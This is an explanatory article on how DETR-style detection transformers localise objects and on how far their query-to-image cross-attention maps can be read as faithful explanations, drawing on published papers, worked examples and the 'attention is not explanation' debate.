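# Explaining detection transformers: what query-to-image cross-attention shows about object localisation, and its limits

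## How does a detection transformer turn an image into boxes?

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in an image, naming the class of each one and drawing a rectangular box around it. A detection transformer is a neural network that does this with the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The first was DETR (DEtection TRansformer), which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. DETR starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from the image through cross-attention, which gives every region of the image a weight. DETR then turns each query into one predicted object or "no object".

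Each weight belongs to a place in the image, so we can draw the weights over the picture as a heat map. The bright part often falls on the object that the detector reports, but where the attention falls, where the object is, and which image evidence the prediction depended on need not match. People commonly conflate them by reading the bright part as showing where the detector found the object, or why it reported it. Distinguishing them requires knowing where the weights come from and what the network does with them.

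### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score it

A detector outputs a list in which each entry has a class, a box and a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector must also determine how long the list should be. The *DETR* documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models, gives an example using a photograph of two cats, two remote controls and a couch. DETR reports exactly those five objects with a confidence above 0.9. It gives the cat on the left a confidence of 0.999 and a box running from pixel (13, 52) to pixel (314, 471).

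To judge a box, researchers compare it with one that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B,G)=\frac{|B\cap G|}{|B\cup G|}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The measure is stricter than it looks, because shifting a box sideways by half its width lowers its IoU with the original to one third.

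Average precision (AP) combines many such comparisons into one score for the detector. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the standard calculation, which starts by ranking all detections of one class by confidence. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with an annotated box exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The main reported figure is AP averaged over all classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, usually multiplied by 100.

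On COCO, a standard collection with 118,000 training images and about seven annotated objects per image, DETR reached 42.0 AP, equalling a carefully tuned version of Faster R-CNN, an established detector of about the same size. DETR was better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4), but it was worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6) and trained slowly. *Object Detection with Transformers* (Shehzadi, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 proposed improvements, many of them aimed at those two weaknesses, and the largest model in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) passes 60 AP in real time. The original DETR is long out of date as a detector, but it is still the natural place to start with attention maps because its cross-attention covers the whole image. Many successors, including RF-DETR, use deformable attention, which samples only a few points.

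### From pixels to 850 cells

The cat photograph measures 480 by 640 pixels. DETR's preprocessing enlarges it to roughly 800 by 1,066, so that the shorter side is 800 pixels. The enlarged image goes into the backbone, a conventional convolutional network (ResNet-50 in the standard model) that was already trained on image classification when Carion and colleagues adopted it. The backbone shrinks each side by a factor of 32, rounding up, which leaves a grid of 25 rows and 34 columns, or 850 cells. Each cell nominally stands for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels and holds 2,048 numbers, which another layer reduces to 256.

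DETR then flattens the grid into a sequence of 850 vectors. A transformer treats its input as an unordered set, so the position of each cell would be lost at this step. Carion and colleagues therefore give every cell a positional encoding, a fixed vector of sines and cosines in which one half encodes the row and the other half the column. The network uses these encodings in every attention layer.

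The cells then pass through the encoder, a stack of six layers. In each layer, self-attention gives every cell a weighted mixture of information from all 850 cells, and then a small feed-forward network processes each cell separately. The output has the same shape as the input: 850 vectors of 256 numbers, in the same grid order. The object queries attend to these vectors, not to the pixels. The mixing matters for accuracy, since a model that Carion and colleagues trained without the encoder scored 3.9 AP lower overall and 6.0 AP lower on large objects.

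### Object queries and the decoder

DETR has 100 object queries, each a vector of 256 numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are then the same for every image, so an object query contains no information about the cats before the decoder runs. The decoder starts with 100 vectors of zeros, one per object query, and adds the object queries to them at each attention step. Because these vectors all start at zero, only the object queries distinguish them from one another.

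Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes that 20 of the 100 queries predicted over the whole COCO validation set. Each query mostly predicted boxes in its own range of positions and sizes, but almost all of them also regularly predicted boxes as wide as the image. The queries do not seem to specialise by class. DETR found all 24 giraffes in an image made for the test, although no training image has more than 13, so there can hardly be a small fixed group of "giraffe queries".

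The decoder also has six layers. In each layer, the 100 vectors first exchange information through self-attention. Cross-attention then gives each vector a weighted sum of vectors computed from the 850 cells, and a feed-forward network processes each result separately. Each step adds its output to its input vector, so each vector accumulates changes over the layers. The decoder processes all 100 vectors in parallel, whereas the original translation model produces words one at a time.

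The self-attention step serves largely to prevent duplicate boxes. Older detectors produce several boxes for the same object, then delete the extras with a hand-written rule called non-maximum suppression. Carion and colleagues applied that rule to DETR's predictions after each decoder layer. It improved the predictions after the first layer, where the vectors do not yet have any information from the image to exchange, but made them slightly worse in the last layers because it deleted correct boxes. AP rose by 8.2 points between the first layer and the last.

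### The attention formula

Vaswani and colleagues describe attention in terms of vectors called queries, keys and values. A query represents the element that receives information. Each element that might supply information has a key and a value. The network compares the key with the query to set a weight, then passes on the value in proportion to that weight.

In DETR's cross-attention, write $x_i$ for the current decoder vector number $i$, $p_i$ for its object query, $e_j$ for the encoder's output at cell $j$, and $s_j$ for that cell's positional encoding. With three learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, the network computes

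$$q_i = W_Q(x_i+p_i),\qquad k_j = W_K(e_j+s_j),\qquad v_j = W_V e_j$$

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{850}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d'}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{850}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the length of these vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. Taking the exponentials and dividing by their sum (together called a softmax) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, three cells with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With 850 cells the average weight is about 0.0012, so a weight of 0.05 is more than 40 times the average.

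The word "query" has two meanings here, which is unfortunate. The query of the formula, $q_i$, is a temporary vector that the network computes afresh in every layer and for every image. The object query, $p_i$, is the learned and unchanging vector that goes into it. (In the encoder the cells supply the queries, and there are no object queries at all.)

The formula adds the positional encoding $s_j$ to the key but not to the value. A cell's position therefore helps to set how much weight the cell gets, but its value vector has no positional encoding added at that step.

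Each DETR layer runs this computation eight times in parallel, each time with separate matrices. Each run is called a head and uses vectors of length $d'=32$. The layer joins the eight results into one vector of 256 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues introduced heads so that the model could attend to different kinds of information at different positions, which averaging in a single head would prevent.

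So each object query has 48 cross-attention maps, one for each of the 8 heads in each of the 6 layers, and each map has 850 weights. That makes 40,800 weights for the left-hand cat's query and about four million for the whole image. Hugging Face's version of DETR can return the weights for every layer and head. Any single picture captioned "cross-attention map" therefore shows either one of these 48 maps or an average over several.

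### From vectors to boxes

After the sixth layer, two small output modules read each of the 100 vectors separately. These modules are also called "heads", but they are unrelated to attention heads. One is a linear layer with a softmax, which gives a probability for each class, including "no object". The other is a three-layer network, which gives four numbers for the box's centre coordinates, height and width, as fractions of the image size.

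These modules receive only the vector. The attention weights affect the box only through the sums $o_i$ that they help form, and other terms also contribute to the vector. No step in DETR takes the attention map itself as an input, so DETR does not get its box by tracing the edge of a bright region in the map.

### How training pairs predictions with objects

An image has no natural order of objects, so before DETR can learn from its mistakes, the training procedure has to settle which prediction should answer for which object. Carion and colleagues pad the list of annotated objects with "no object" entries until it has 100 members; an image with five objects gets 95 of them. They then look for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. For a real object with class $c$ and box $b$, and a prediction with class probabilities $\hat p$ and box $\hat b$, the cost is

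$$-\hat p(c)+5\,\lVert b-\hat b\rVert_1+2\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GIoU}}(b,\hat b)$$

The middle term adds up the errors in the four box coordinates. The last term is a loss based on generalised IoU, a variant of IoU that still separates near misses from distant ones when the boxes do not overlap. Pairing a prediction with "no object" adds nothing to the total. The Hungarian algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the set of pairs with the lowest total without trying every combination.

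This invented example has two objects, a cat and a remote, and three predictions. "Box error" stands for the last two terms of the cost.

| Prediction | Probability of cat / remote / no object | Box error to cat / remote | Cost for cat | Cost for remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.3 / 4.0 | −0.60 | 3.95 |
| B | 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.4 / 3.5 | −0.30 | 3.40 |
| C | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.30 | 3.8 / 0.5 | 3.70 | −0.10 |

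The pairing with the lowest total, −0.70, matches A to the cat and C to the remote. B gets "no object", although its box fits the cat nearly as well as A's.

Once the pairing is fixed, each prediction adds to the training loss the negative logarithm of the probability it gave its assigned class. Predictions paired with real objects also add their box error. A contributes 0.11 + 0.3 and C contributes 0.51 + 0.5. B gave "no object" a probability of only 0.2, which would add 1.61, but Carion and colleagues divide this term by ten because "no object" entries vastly outnumber real ones, so B contributes 0.16. Training thus pushes B to predict "no object" instead of a cat, which is how DETR learns to report each object once. The same loss applies after every decoder layer.

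The attention weights appear nowhere in that sum. B's attention may sit squarely on the cat, just as A's may, and the loss has no term that would reward or punish it. Training does shape the weights, since changing them changes the boxes and classes, but any pattern of weights that leads to the right output will do. (Carion and colleagues did build an extension for segmentation that computes its own attention heat maps and learns from object outlines. Those maps belong to an added module, separate from the decoder's cross-attention.)

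More generally, the loss is a poor guide to what the network encodes. In *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) trained small networks to estimate an object's distance from the camera using the final decoder vectors of DETR and four related detectors. The estimates were surprisingly good, even though the detectors had learned only from 2D boxes and class names.

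### Faithful and plausible explanations

If nothing in training ties the attention weights to the object, a map that covers the cat is an interesting fact about the network, but it may not explain the detection. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A heat map over the cat is plausible at a glance, but it is faithful only if the "cat" output depended on what the map highlights.

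Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made labels, because both bring in ideas of what the model should have done. In detection, the annotated box is such a label, so measuring how much of a map falls inside the box tests whether the map agrees with the annotator. They also warn against assuming without evidence that a mechanism is transparent, and they use attention as their example.

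Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured faithfulness and plausibility separately in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. They scored faithfulness by deleting or inserting the highlighted parts of the image and recording how the model's performance changed. They scored plausibility by comparing the heat maps with records of where people looked during the same task. They then tuned the heat maps to resemble the human records. This made the maps more plausible but less faithful for image classifiers, while both scores rose for two object detectors, neither of them a transformer. Making a map more plausible can therefore raise or lower its faithfulness, and we can't tell which has happened from how convincing the map looks.

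Deletion tests also rest on assumptions, and there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls this an open problem because the available tests make different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation to fail on some inputs because it simplifies the model, so they proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. In DETR, for example, a map could be a good guide to one detection and a bad guide to another.

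## What does a cross-attention map show, and why does it look like a detection?

### Drawing the map

Someone has to build a picture of DETR's attention from the stored weights, because the model doesn't output one. Every step involves a choice that changes how the picture looks.

To find the query for the left-hand cat in the photograph of two cats, we run the detector, keep the predictions above some confidence (say 0.9), and note which of the 100 queries produced the prediction for that cat. In this photograph, five queries pass the threshold. The other 95 also have attention weights, but we don't plot them, so a viewer only sees maps from queries that produced a confident prediction.

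That still leaves the query's 48 maps to choose from. Averaging over heads is convenient but dilutes what any single head does. If one head gives a cell a weight of 0.40 and the other seven give it nearly nothing, the average is about 0.05. The choice of layer also matters. *Box-DETR* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) plots the part of the attention score that depends on position in DAB-DETR, a later detector. Each head marked a small spot in early layers, which widened and changed shape in deeper layers but hardly moved. An early map from such a model would therefore highlight a smaller area than a late one for the same object.

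Next we put the 850 weights back in their grid and stretch it over the photograph. Each cell covers about 19 by 19 pixels of the original picture. Most plotting software can blend neighbouring cells, which gives soft outlines that look more precise than the weights are.

The last choice is the colour scale. *DESTR* (He and Todorovic), a paper on another DETR successor, plots the square roots of the weights to make them easier to see. A weight of 0.05 is about 42 times the average weight in our grid, but its square root is only 6.5 times the square root of that average, so faint regions become much more visible. Another option is to give the largest weight in each map the brightest colour, which makes a map that peaks at 0.01 look as definite as one that peaks at 0.5.

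### Heads, legs and box edges

Carion and colleagues plotted the decoder's attention for every predicted object in a few COCO images, with one colour per object. They used a variant of DETR whose grid has twice the resolution in each direction, so their maps are finer than the standard model's. They found that the attention was "fairly local" and mostly on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. The middle of an animal's body got much less, although it makes up most of the animal's area in the image.

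Their explanation is that the encoder has already separated the objects from one another, so the decoder only needs the extremities to work out the class and the boundaries. They had some evidence for the first half, because the encoder's self-attention maps, plotted from a few points in an image, seemed to separate one object from the next. They did not test the second half, though they could have done so with a model they had trained without an encoder. If the explanation is right, that model's decoder should have to spread its attention more widely over each object. They reported the model's accuracy, but no maps from its decoder. The finding that the decoder attends to extremities also rests on example images, and they gave no count of how often it holds.

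It makes sense for a detector to attend to an object's extremities, because the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points completely determine its bounding box.

### Content and position

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, reached a more detailed account of the same behaviour while working on a different problem. DETR needs about 500 epochs (passes through the training images) to reach its full accuracy, and they wanted to know why. They started from the score that sets each attention weight. In the notation used above, and leaving out the learned matrices, the score for query $i$ and cell $j$ expands into four terms:

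$$(x_i+p_i)\cdot(e_j+s_j)=x_i\cdot e_j+x_i\cdot s_j+p_i\cdot e_j+p_i\cdot s_j$$

The last term compares the object query with the cell's positional encoding. Both are fixed after training, so this term gives the same map for every image of a given size. Anything specific to the image has to come from the other three terms. The decoder vector $x_i$ appears in two of them, and has to match the cell's content in one and its position in the other. Meng and colleagues argue that training is slow because the model has to learn both matches at once.

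Their model, Conditional DETR, joins the content and position vectors end to end instead of adding them. The cross terms disappear and two remain:

$$x_i\cdot e_j+r_i\cdot s_j$$

The first is the content term and the second is the spatial term. The new vector $r_i$ is a spatial query, which the network computes in three steps:

1. It gives each object query a reference point in the image.
2. It encodes that point with the same kind of sines and cosines as the cells. At this stage, the dot product with the cells' encodings would give a blob centred on the reference point.
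3. It multiplies the encoding, number by number, by a vector computed from the previous layer's output. This moves the blob, for example to the object's left edge, and stretches it to suit the object's size.

The exponential in the softmax turns this sum into a product of two factors:

$$\alpha_{ij}\propto \exp(x_i\cdot e_j)\,\exp(r_i\cdot s_j)$$

(This again leaves out the scaling by vector length.) A cell therefore generally needs both a high content factor and a high spatial factor to get a large weight. In one of the paper's examples, an image with two cows, the content term alone highlights similar regions on both animals. Suppose two such regions each have a content factor of 20, and the spatial factor is 10 on the cow being detected and 0.1 on the other. The products are 200 and 2, so the other cow nearly disappears from the map.

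Meng and colleagues plotted the eight heads separately and found that four of them each covered a band across a different edge of the box. A fifth covered a small region inside the object, and the remaining three were duplicates for the top edge, the bottom edge and the interior. An average over these eight heads would therefore count the top and bottom edges twice and the left and right edges once, for reasons unrelated to the object. The duplicates could also change when the team retrained the model, with almost no effect on accuracy, so "head 3" in one trained model need not cover the same region in another.

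The interior head's map mainly followed the spatial term and stayed small, which is surprising if you expect attention to cover the object. Meng and colleagues suggest that one small region may hold enough information to classify the object. This is plausible because the encoder mixes so much information between cells beforehand.

Is the edge pattern useful to the detector, or just a pretty picture? The training runs give some evidence that it is useful. After 50 epochs, the original DETR's position-dependent attention missed two of the four edges in the example shown, and the model scored 34.9 AP. After 500 epochs it found all four, and the score was 42.0. Conditional DETR found all four after only 50 epochs and scored 40.9. Part of that gain came from other changes to the training loss and the box prediction, which took DETR to 36.9 without the new spatial query. Adding the spatial query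 supplied the other 4.0 points. That comparison is well controlled, but it shows the value of a better positional signal in the attention. The link to the maps runs through a handful of examples. (The maps of the original DETR in this comparison also leave out the two terms that involve cell content, so they are not full cross-attention maps.)

Content and position are not as separate as they appear in the formula. Meng and colleagues note that the decoder vector, which they call the content query, also carries spatial information. So does the content of the cells. When Carion and colleagues removed all the spatial encodings from DETR, it still scored 32.8 AP, against 40.6 for the full version. Without those encodings, the transformer could only have learned where a cell was from the backbone's features. A map of the "content" term may therefore partly reflect position.

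He and Todorovic read DETR's maps differently. To them, its cross-attention appears to focus on the parts of an object that best distinguish its class, which may not help to place the box. A giraffe's head is both an extremity and a distinctive feature, so the two readings often fit the same pixels. They differ over whether the attention serves to classify the object or to locate it, and a map can't settle this because DETR uses the same attention weights to predict both the class and the box.

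He and Todorovic therefore built DESTR with two separate cross-attention branches, one for the class and one for the box. In their example, the class branch highlights characteristic parts, while the box branch covers more of the same area and puts higher weights on horizontal and vertical edges. This is again only one example, but if it is typical, an ordinary DETR map is a compromise between classifying the object and predicting its box, and it would be a mistake to read all of it as evidence for the label "cat".

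### What the object queries bring

Some of what appears in a map comes from the object query rather than the image. The decoder starts with only the object queries, so in the first layer each object query's vector in the attention formula is the same for every image, and only the cells differ. A bright area in a first-layer map can therefore partly reflect where that object query usually finds objects.

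Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes predicted by 20 object queries and found that the queries preferred certain positions and sizes. They drew each box as a dot at its centre, with one colour for small boxes, one for large horizontal boxes and one for large vertical boxes. A typical query had several clusters of dots, which they describe as different modes of operation. Nearly every query could produce image-wide boxes, and they suggest that these boxes reflect the kinds of objects that are common in COCO.

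DETR found 24 giraffes in a synthetic image, which is evidence against strong specialisation of queries by class. A second test gives stronger evidence. Carion and colleagues repeated one square image of an object on a 10 by 10 grid and hid some of the copies at random, so the copies stayed the same size however many were visible. They did this 100 times with different copies hidden, for several classes. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible. Each detection takes a separate query, so half of the queries must have reported the same class at once. Beyond 50 it began to miss some, and with all 100 visible it found only 30 on average. Carion and colleagues attribute this to how little such images resemble the training data.

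An object query is tied to a particular object only once the decoder has run. Before that, it is roughly biased towards some places and sizes, and it may end up predicting a giraffe, a bus or nothing. The Hugging Face documentation says that each object query "will look for a particular object in the image", which is a handy simplification.

### The case for reading a map as a location

Many researchers read the maps as showing where the detector found each object. Singh (2026) writes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, that the cross-attention layers determine where each query looks. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) go further in *EIVE* and treat a query's cross-attention as the visual explanation of the object that query predicts.

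The weaker of these readings has decent support. Each detection in DETR comes from a single query, so we know which query's attention to plot. Each weight corresponds to a known image location and the weights sum to 1, so we can measure the share of a query's attention that falls in any region. In the published examples, the attention falls on the reported object or its edges, even when a similar object is nearby. The cow example is useful because a network that only matched appearances would have highlighted both animals.

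Together, this suggests that the query collected much of its information from around the object, and that the map is a fair clue to the object's rough position. How good a clue it is depends on the object's size. The left-hand cat's box covers 41% of the photograph, so even if the query spread its attention evenly over the whole image, 41% of it would fall inside the box. A map with half its weight on that cat is therefore only slightly more concentrated there than an even spread, whereas half the weight on a distant bird would be far more than an even spread would put there.

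### A precise box from a few cells

It is a mistake to treat the bright region as the detector's estimate of the object's extent. The output module that predicts the box does not take the map as input. For the cat, it predicts a box centred about 26% of the way across the image and 54% of the way down, spanning 47% of the image's width and 87% of its height. The box need not line up with the bright region, and its centre could easily fall in one of the darkest parts of the map.

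In an extreme invented case, four heads each put all their weight on one cell, at the cat's left, right, top and bottom edges, and we draw the average of the four. The map has four bright cells, while the cat's box covers about 350, so the IoU between the bright region and the box is only about 0.01. The predicted box could still be perfect, because those four cells may supply everything the output module needs.

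Attention spread neatly over the whole cat also doesn't guarantee a good box, since the module still has to turn the vector into the right coordinates. The grid is also too coarse to account for DETR's best boxes. Moving the cat's box sideways by one cell, or 19 pixels, lowers its IoU with the original to 0.88, which fails the two strictest thresholds used for AP. A box that passes them needs finer information than the position of the brightest cell, and that information must come from what the cells contain.

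### What it takes to turn attention into an outline

The segmentation extension that Carion and colleagues built does turn attention heat maps into object outlines. Its task is panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel either to a countable object ("things" such as cats) or to a background material ("stuff" such as sky). They first trained DETR to predict boxes for both kinds. Then they added a mask head, which works as follows:

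1. It takes the final decoder vector for each object and computes new attention scores between that vector and the encoder's output. This gives several small heat maps per object.
2. A convolutional network enlarges and refines the heat maps, using finer features from the backbone, until there is one value for every 4 by 4 pixels.
3. Each pixel goes to the object whose mask has the highest score there.

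Intel's *models.segmentation*, which documents code of the same design, describes an attention module that returns only the softmax weights, without multiplying them by values. Unlike in the decoder, the module's output is therefore the heat map, which a later network takes as input.

The training differs as well. The mask head learns from human-made outlines, with a loss that directly rewards overlap between the predicted and true masks. Carion and colleagues got similar results whether they trained it together with the rest of DETR or alone for 25 epochs with everything else frozen. The frozen version is more informative because the decoder's own cross-attention maps do not change, so the system's ability to outline objects comes from the added attention weights, network and labels.

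With the standard backbone, the resulting model scored 43.4 on panoptic quality, a measure out of 100 that combines finding the right segments with outlining them well. Panoptic FPN, an established segmentation model that Carion and colleagues retrained for a fair comparison, scored 42.4. DETR's lead came from the background, where it scored 36.3 against 32.3. It was slightly behind on countable objects, at 48.2 against 49.2, and much further behind on mask AP, which applies the AP calculation to outlines of countable objects, at 31.1 against 37.7.

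Facebook's DETR code repository lists a box AP of 38.8 for the same model, 7.7 points above its mask AP. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because an outline is harder to match than a rectangle. Carion and colleagues give no score for the heat maps before the convolutional network refines them, so we don't know how much attention contributes to the finished masks.

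## What does a cross-attention map leave out?

A cross-attention weight sets how much of one cell's value vector goes into one head's sum, in one layer. The map shows these weights but leaves out the value vectors, where each cell's information came from, and what the rest of the decoder did with the sum. For any of these reasons, the brightest cell may not match the image evidence that mattered most.

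### Value vectors

Suppose a query gives one cell a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. For each unit of weight, the first cell's value vector adds 0.2 to the "cat" score and the second cell's adds 5. Their contributions are

$$0.9\times 0.2=0.18\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 5=0.5$$

The first cell is nine times as bright on the map, but the second contributes nearly three times as much to the score. (The real score isn't a simple sum like this, because later steps in the decoder are not linear.)

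*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of value vectors in BERT, an early transformer language model, after each head's output matrix had transformed them. The lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, a much smaller difference than in the example. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times the length of the shortest.

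BERT gave very large weights to the marker that separates two passages of text, but the marker's value vectors were short, so it contributed little. This makes sense because a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful for the head to collect. The head can then put the weight on something with a short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output. DETR's heads have the same constraint, so a bright patch of empty wall on a DETR map might also contribute little. Kobayashi and colleagues did not study detectors, so this is only a possibility.

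They did study cross-attention in a German-to-English translation model. Ranking the source words by the length of the weighted vector, instead of by the weight alone, matched them to their translations more accurately. They measured accuracy against human-made word alignments, so this result is more about plausibility than faithfulness.

A value vector's direction matters as well as its length. A long value vector can shift the decoder vector in a way that changes the predicted box but not the class, or that makes the class less likely.

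### Evidence against the prediction

The softmax makes every attention weight positive, but a cell can lower a class's score. If the second cell in the example subtracted 5 per unit of weight instead of adding 5, its contribution would be −0.5, but the map would not change.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this happens. They removed the part of the input with the largest explanation score, then recorded the model's confidence in its original answer. If the score is positive, the confidence should fall. If it rises instead, the explanation has the wrong sign, which they call a faithfulness violation.

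Liu and colleagues tested two transformers that answer questions about images. Removing the most attended part of the input raised the model's confidence in 45.4% of cases, compared with 46.8% when random scores replaced attention. Some of those rises may come from the removal itself, since a model can behave oddly when part of its input is missing. They averaged the results of three removal methods to reduce this problem.

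The weights were still informative about larger groups of parts. When Liu and colleagues removed groups of highly ranked parts, up to half of the input, confidence fell by 0.136 on average, against 0.028 for random groups. But the single most attended part was about as likely to hurt the answer as to help it.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient (how much the output would change if the weight rose slightly) largely fixed this. In one comparison on visual question answering, the violation rate fell from 40% to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and using only its size gave 25%. The size can't turn a positive score negative, so it must have helped by picking out a different part of the input. Raw attention evidently lacks a sign and also often ranks the wrong part of the input first. Relevance propagation, which combines weights and gradients across layers, had a violation rate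 of 21% on the two transformers, so it is only a partial remedy.

### Heads, layers and other queries

The same attention weight generally has different effects in different heads, because each head has its own value matrix. Averaging over heads hides this. If one head gives cell A a weight of 0.4, another gives cell B 0.4, and the other six give both cells nothing, A and B look equally bright in the average, even though the second head may have almost no effect on the class. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments on language models in which removing some heads with high attention weights barely affected performance, while some less conspicuous heads proved essential. To find such heads in a detector, we have to disable heads and see what changes, because the maps don't show how much each head affects the output.

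Averaging over layers has a different problem, because each cross-attention step only adds its result to the vector that came in:

$$x_i'=\mathrm{norm}\big(x_i+L\,[o_i^{(1)};\dots;o_i^{(8)}]\big)$$

Here $o_i^{(1)}$ to $o_i^{(8)}$ are the outputs of the eight heads, $L$ is the matrix that combines them, and "norm" rescales the result. The incoming $x_i$ reaches the next step through the residual path, which bypasses the attention weights. A map from the sixth layer therefore shows only where the last addition came from. If the vector already had enough information after the fourth layer to identify the cat, the sixth layer's attention could be mostly on the couch and the label would still be "cat".

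A query's vector can also get information from other queries through self-attention. The cat query's vector could get information about the couch from the couch query's vector, even if the cat query gives no weight to the cells on the couch. The cross-attention map also doesn't show when a query that attends to the cat outputs "no object" because another query is already predicting the cat.

The feed-forward networks then transform each vector again. When Carion and colleagues removed them from the transformer's layers, leaving only attention, DETR lost 2.3 AP. The networks clearly matter, but removing them also cut the model's parameters by about 30%, so the loss doesn't isolate what they do.

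### Encoder mixing

After six layers of self-attention in the encoder, a cell's vector describes much more than the patch of image beneath it, although we have assumed otherwise so far. Speech and language researchers call this context mixing.

A small invented example shows what it does to a map. A query gives cell A a weight of 0.8, cell B a weight of 0.2 and cell C nothing. But the encoder has already mixed the cells. A's vector now consists of 30% information from A's own patch, 10% from B's and 60% from C's. B's vector consists of 20% from A, 70% from B and 10% from C. We can multiply the weights through:

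| Image patch | Weight on the map | Share of the information collected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 |

Half of the information comes from a patch that is completely dark on the map. The map can therefore highlight places whose pixels the model didn't use and leave out pixels that mattered.

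To see how much DETR benefits from its encoder, Carion and colleagues trained separate models with different numbers of encoder layers:

| Encoder layers | AP | AP on large objects | AP on small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 58.6 | 18.5 |
| 6 (standard) | 40.6 | 60.2 | 19.9 |
| 12 | 41.6 | 61.9 | 19.8 |

Removing the encoder reduces accuracy most on large objects, as we would expect if the encoder combines information from distant cells, since a large object covers many cells. But the model without an encoder had about 8 million fewer parameters, which may explain some of the drop. The experiment also didn't measure how much information moves between any two cells, which we would need to know to correct a map.

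### The backbone's field of view

Some mixing happens even before the encoder. A cell's receptive field, the area of pixels that can affect its vector, is much larger than the cell's nominal patch.

The backbone builds up this receptive field through layers of small filters, many of which combine a position with its immediate neighbours. At the end of the backbone, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so each such filter extends the receptive field by 32 pixels in every direction. In the standard ResNet-50, the final receptive field is a square 427 pixels wide, or about 13 cells, which covers roughly a fifth of the enlarged cat photograph. Pixels near the centre of the square usually have far more influence than those near its edge, so the effective area is smaller. Even without the encoder, though, a cross-attention map would not show which pixels the model used.

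### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who study language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

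They mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They measured a word's importance in two ways, by its gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. On a set of movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65, and it rose on every other dataset too. This result bears most directly on DETR, because we should see it if encoder mixing is a large part of the problem.

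To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights by hand and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised entirely different words and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by just 0.006. Some tasks were exceptions. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, for example, a few telltale words decide the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

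In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained component that computes the weights and chosen new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

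Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran the experiment they thought Jain and Wallace should have run, training whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905 on F1 (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1), against 0.902 for the original. But the new weights worked less well when used to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. That network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights evidently carried information about which words matter.

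I think the two papers are mostly compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that you can't infer from a map that the prediction needed that pattern of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned pattern is not arbitrary, but conceded that their results should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached much the same conclusion after altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, and that gradients often predicted the effect of an attention weight better than its size did.

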